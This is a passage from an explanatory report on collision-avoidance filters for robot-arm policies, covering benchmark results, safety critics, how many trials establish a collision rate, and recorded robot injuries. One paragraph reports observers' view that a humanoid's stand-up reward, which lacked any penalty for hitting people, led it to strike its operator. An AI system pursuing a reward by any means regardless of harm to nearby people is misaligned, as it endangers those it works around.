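4. Find the joint movement closest to the policy's plan that satisfies the control barrier rule at every sample point.

Step 2 uses Poisson's equation, which also describes the shape of a stretched membrane under even pressure. In one dimension, between two boxes 40 cm apart, one solution is

h(x) = x × (0.4 − x)

where x is the distance from the left box in metres. The function is zero at both boxes and highest halfway between them. With the constant α = 2 from the earlier barrier example, a point on the arm may approach the left box at 0.30 m/s from 10 cm away and at about 0.04 m/s from 2 cm away. The equation gives a smooth function for obstacles of any shape, so nobody has to write a formula for each one.

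The team tested the filter on *SafeLIBERO*, which adds obstacles to a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. The obstacle is either near the target or along the path to the destination. Each method had 1,600 runs with π0.5 as the policy. The comparison included VLSA, an earlier filter that encloses the most threatening obstacle in an ellipsoid and protects only the gripper.

| Filter | Task completed | No collision | Both |
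|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without points on the held object | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA, but it did not complete more tasks safely. In about 39% of its runs, the arm avoided every obstacle but failed the task. Sometimes the policy kept moving the arm toward an object that the filter prevented it from touching. In other runs, the arm needed a long detour, which the policy's short plans did not include.

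Collisions remained in 8.8% of runs even though the simulated sensors had no noise. Wilkinson and colleagues give three causes, two of which would also apply to a real arm. A filter cannot avoid an obstacle that no sensor has detected, and an object can slip in the gripper after the filter has estimated its position. The third cause is an artefact of the simulator, which surrounds objects with simplified shapes that can extend beyond their visible surfaces. Touching these invisible edges can push the arm off course and into the obstacle. The team counted a collision only when the visible surfaces overlapped or the obstacle moved without a recorded contact.

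The real-arm tests used a Franka FR3 with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. The policy had learned from 430 obstacle-free demonstrations to put a banana into a bowl. On a cluttered table, it completed the task with and without the filter, but it hit several objects without the filter and none with it. In another trial, the arm moved the banana twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, and h stayed positive throughout. Wilkinson and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran, so the tests show that the system can work on a real arm but not how often it fails.

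### Objects in the gripper

When a robot lifts a cup, collision checks have to include the cup as part of the robot's shape. If the empty gripper would clear a box by 3 cm, a cup hanging 5 cm below the fingers will hit it. In the SafeLIBERO tests, ignoring the held object raised the collision rate from 8.8% to 23.3%.

VLPSA encloses the grasped object in a box, enlarges the box by the furthest distance the object might shift in the grasp, and places sample points around it. On the real arm, the program trims this region wherever the sensors detect empty space. Its guarantee assumes that the object shifts no further than that distance relative to the gripper. A half-full bag that swings, or a towel that unfolds, would break this assumption. A larger allowance covers more movement but leaves the arm less free space.

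To avoid mapping the arm itself as an obstacle, the program discards any sensor reading within a few centimetres of the arm's calculated surface. If a box is already inside this zone when the robot starts, the program may never add the box to the map.

### Moving obstacles and people

Many camera-based filters locate obstacles only once, at the start of a run, because the vision-language model that identifies them is too slow to run continuously. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster source of information, the policy itself. An *attention head* is a component of the network that gives some parts of the image more weight than others, and one head in the policy π0.5 concentrated on the object the arm was about to handle. The paper's filter reads this head at every step, exempts that object and treats everything else as an obstacle. A separate program tracks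 where the objects are.

Reading the attention head takes less than a millisecond. The complete filter takes 49 ms, just inside the 50 ms between commands.

The team added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared the new filter with one that receives the obstacle's exact initial position but never updates it. The table shows the share of runs with a collision, averaged over the four groups of tasks.

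| Filter | Stationary obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% |
| Obstacle located once, at the start | 21% | 71% |
| Obstacles tracked at every step | 27% | 27% |

The outdated map gave almost no protection once the obstacle moved. Tracking reduced the share of runs with a collision by 44 percentage points, but more than a quarter of runs still had one. The obstacles in these runs were slower than the arm. The filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something. It also doesn't update the object shapes it estimated from the first images. When the arm blocks the camera's view of an obstacle, the program assumes the obstacle is still where it was last visible.

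Wilkinson and colleagues protect the whole arm and refresh the map 40 times a second, but fast movement limits their filter too. They combine a coarse grid of the whole workspace with a fine grid around the task, because a single fine grid would take 262 ms to process instead of 8.5 ms. A hand moving at 2 m/s travels 52 cm in 262 ms. The real laser scanners scan every 50 ms, and the hand still moves 10 cm between scans. If the hand approaches faster than the arm can retreat, no filter can prevent contact, however good its map. Beaudin and colleagues' guarantee for X-Safe doesn't cover such cases.

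### Recognising danger without finding a safe action

Another way to make a policy safer is to generate several possible actions and execute the one with the lowest predicted risk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues built their conservative safety critic on this idea. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tests in simulation whether learned models can make this choice.

At each decision, the policy proposes 16 half-second chunks of ten commands, and the robot executes the first five commands of one chunk. A run counts as unsafe if the robot pushes a bystander object by more than 5 mm, applies more than 200 N, hits itself or tilts a carried object too far. On the LIBERO-10 tasks, π0.5 completed 88% of runs, but only 70.5% of runs were safe.

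Bolla first measured how much a perfect model could help, using an exact copy of the simulator as the model. The program simulates the chunk of actions the policy would normally execute. If this chunk breaks a rule, the program simulates the other 15 candidate chunks and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also considers two prepared escape movements: a small lift, and a small lift away from the nearest bystander object. This raised the share of safe runs on LIBERO-10 from 70.5% to 94%, while the success rate fell from 88% to 83%.

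He then trained six safety critics on 46,202 decisions, using the simulator to label all 16 chunks at each decision. Such critics are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a critic gives a randomly chosen dangerous case a higher risk than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The critics scored up to 0.864 when ranking cases across all decisions. When ranking the 16 chunks at a single decision, the five critics that took the chunks as input scored only 0.551 to 0.560.

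The sixth critic received information only about the current situation, not the proposed chunk, and it also scored 0.864 across all decisions. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the arm is near the box in half of all decisions, where 80% of its possible actions are dangerous, and far from it in the other half, where 2% are. A critic that outputs only "near" or "far" has an AUROC of about 0.90, but it gives every action near the box the same risk, so it can't help the arm choose among them.

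The critics had few examples from which to learn the difference between safe and unsafe action chunks, because only 1,641 of the training decisions, fewer than 4%, included both. When the policy's normal chunk was unsafe but a safe one existed, the best critic chose a safe one 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice. Training on more decisions that include both might improve the critics' ranking, but giving the existing ones more weight didn't measurably help in Bolla's tests.

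Small errors in the positions given to the perfect model also removed much of its safety benefit. A median error of 3.2 mm reduced the gain in safety by 70% on one group of tasks and by 34% on LIBERO-10. One program that located objects from images had a median error of only 0.56 mm for bystander objects, but a tenth of its errors exceeded 3.4 mm. Its errors removed more of the gain than evenly spread errors with about the same median.

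For about 44% of the unsafe chunks, none of the policy's 64 alternatives was safe either, so a robot also needs an escape movement that doesn't come from the policy. With π0.5, trying only the two escape movements whenever the normal chunk looked unsafe came within four percentage points of the full method's safety rate. Both versions needed an exact simulator, and the full method took 5 to 8 seconds per dangerous decision, during which a real arm would have to wait.

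### When the filter pushes the policy off its path

A filter changes where the robot goes, and the policy may have no training data for the new position. If the filter moves the gripper 10 cm to the side to avoid the box, a policy trained only on straight approaches may fail to continue towards the cup. The filter's corrections cause the same distribution shift that lets copying errors build up.

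Huang and colleagues measured the effect by adding a VLSA-type filter to their real arm. They compared three sets of demonstrations, each with 200 recordings per task. The *direct* set contained only the normal path. In the *varied* set, most recordings followed a path that was curved or offset to one side, with no obstacle present. In the *avoidance* set, most went over or around an obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task without a collision.

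| Demonstrations and filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct, with filter | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance, with filter | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

The filter prevented collisions in every run, whichever demonstrations the policy had learned from. After training on direct demonstrations, π0.5 completed the sponge task in 5% of runs with the filter and 30% without it. Training on varied demonstrations restored its performance, and nobody had to predict where an obstacle would be. In another test, the policy learned to close the drawer from 100 direct demonstrations of that task and 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task. It succeeded in 65% of runs, so some of the ability to continue after a correction carried over from the sponge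 task.

Even after training on demonstrations, π0.5 needed the filter to avoid collisions reliably. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of sponge-task runs after varied demonstrations and 65% after avoidance demonstrations. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%. The filter prevented every collision in those tests, but it protected only the gripper and relied on a detector to find the obstacle in the image.

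Other changes after training can be harder to notice. Arkhangelskiy varied the positions of the external camera and the container into which the arm placed objects. When the camera and container were on opposite sides, a second container partly blocked the view. The completion rate dropped from 58% to 36% for the policy GR00T N1.6 and from 51% to 45% for π0.5. A filter that relied on the same camera could fail to detect a box for the same reason.

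### What does a run without collisions prove?

Suppose each run has the same probability p of a collision and the runs are independent. The chance of N runs without a collision is (1 − p)^N. The highest rate still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3 / N

| Runs, all without a collision | Highest compatible collision rate |
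|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that a robot collides in fewer than one run in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a collision. At two minutes per run, including the reset, that is 100 hours. If one collision occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 runs. Even at a rate of one collision per 1,000 runs, an arm that does 500 runs a day would hit something every other day on average.

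A team needs about 2,300 runs with each of two methods to have an 80% chance of detecting that robots collide in 1% of runs with one method and 2% with the other.

These calculations assume independent runs, but runs with the same lighting, table and obstacle tend to succeed or fail together. If a team does ten runs in each of ten scenes, and the outcomes within a scene have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 runs contain about as much information as

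100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18

independent ones. The highest compatible rate is then about 15% instead of 3%. Collisions also cluster within a run. In the simulated tests of *SafeManip* (2026), a run with at least one contact violation had 3.1 to 4.5 of them on average. Counting only whether a run included a collision misses these repeated impacts, while treating each impact as a separate accident exaggerates the number of bad runs.

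More runs can't establish the safety of a policy that changes every few seconds, because no version lasts for 3,000 runs. Collision-free runs from this morning are weak evidence about the version controlling the arm this afternoon. A fixed filter is easier to test because its results with different policies can be pooled. In the main comparison by Huang and colleagues, the filter had no collisions in 240 runs with six policies per task pair, which would limit its collision rate to about 1.2% if the runs were independent. But this limit applies only to similar policies and obstacles. A policy that keeps learning may exploit a gap in the filter by issuing commands that the earlier policies never issued.

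### What do hardware studies report?

Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 papers on vision-language-action (VLA) models from 2023 to 2025 that included tests on real robots. The studies typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals. If a robot succeeds in seven of ten trials, its true success rate could be from 40% to 89%. A larger study that he cites as an exception used 50 real trials per condition and formal statistical tests.

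Some papers acknowledge that small numbers of trials give imprecise success rates. *RoboLab* (2026) estimates that after ten trials, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points in either direction, and it recommends at least 100 trials. *NoTVLA* (2025) describes its 20-trial hardware results as sanity checks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, also recommends about 100 real trials for each reported rate, and it quotes a warning that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. A hundred trials can distinguish a good policy from a mediocre one, but even if none includes a collision, the true collision rate could be 3%.

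Practical limits keep the numbers of training runs and trials small. In *RoboPSer* (2026), a robot hand learned to spin a pen, and each training run took hours of supervised work on hardware. The team trained once per configuration, and for some tests reduced the number of trials from 50 to between 10 and 40 to limit wear and overheating. With only one training run, we can't tell how much the result depended on luck. Two runs of the same algorithm could have very different numbers of collisions, depending on which movements the robot happens to try first.

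Arkhangelskiy's benchmark reports safety stops separately from other failures, which is still unusual. Safety stops ended between 0% and 12.2% of episodes, depending on the policy. The policy with no safety stops dropped the most objects outside the workspace, and a single failure rate would have hidden this difference. But a safety stop isn't necessarily a collision, and these figures come from policies that had already finished training.

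Counts of collisions during training are harder to find in published results. Some of the hardware studies discussed earlier, such as those by Yang and by Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues, report how many collisions or falls occurred during learning. Others, including those by Luo and colleagues and by Su and colleagues, do not.

Other papers report no violations in training because the training involved no real robot. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes four methods as completely safe during training because their policies trained inside a learned simulator. A conventional algorithm that trained directly in the test environment spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. That environment was also simulated, a driving game, so the comparison doesn't show how a real car would behave.

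A useful report would give the number of collisions per hour of hardware training, how hard they were, and how often a person or filter intervened. It would also include collisions the team caused on purpose to collect data. Without these figures, a method can appear safer only because a careful operator stopped the robot early.

### Accidents outside the laboratory

There appears to be no public record of a robot injuring someone while learning by trial and error on hardware. Damage to the robots is better documented. For example, a four-legged robot's leg broke during experiments by Lupu and colleagues. Robots have also injured people in demonstrations and tests, but few reports include the type of controller used.

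In the most serious recent case, a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial arts show at a Chinese museum, and she lost four teeth, according to OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). This entry in a public incident monitor is an AI-generated summary and doesn't specify whether the robot was running a learned policy. Weeks earlier, humanoid makers had told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids, according to humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*.

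Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes an injury to which a learned controller may have contributed. A Unitree G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd, and a man who seemed to be its operator tried to catch it. On the ground, the robot thrashed its limbs and hit him in the nose. In a repost of the article, observers attribute the thrashing to reinforcement learning that trained the robot to stand up after a fall by any means. This is plausible because a reward for standing up quickly doesn't penalize hitting a person unless engineers add that penalty. But the observers were outsiders interpreting a video, without data from the robot.

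A Unitree G1 humanoid that was copying a person's movements kicked an engineer during a test, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). Copying a kick accurately is dangerous if the system doesn't check who is standing in front of the robot. Such accidents can also happen without learned control. A humanoid with programmed dance movements unexpectedly hugged a student at a university event, which OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) attributes to signal interference.

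Reports of damaged robots leave similar gaps. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that ran into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. "Training" here may mean that the robot was rehearsing with a finished policy rather than learning one.

The small number of known injuries is weak evidence of safety because few people work near these machines. Most humanoids operate in confined industrial spaces, according to Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026). This is beginning to change. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Agility Robotics presented a humanoid designed to work close to people.

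In 2018, an employee entered an industrial robot cell to adjust a sensor, stayed to watch the robots run, and died when one of them struck his head, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*. The account doesn't mention a learned controller, but a person who resets the scene between training episodes enters the robot's workspace far more often than a maintenance worker does.
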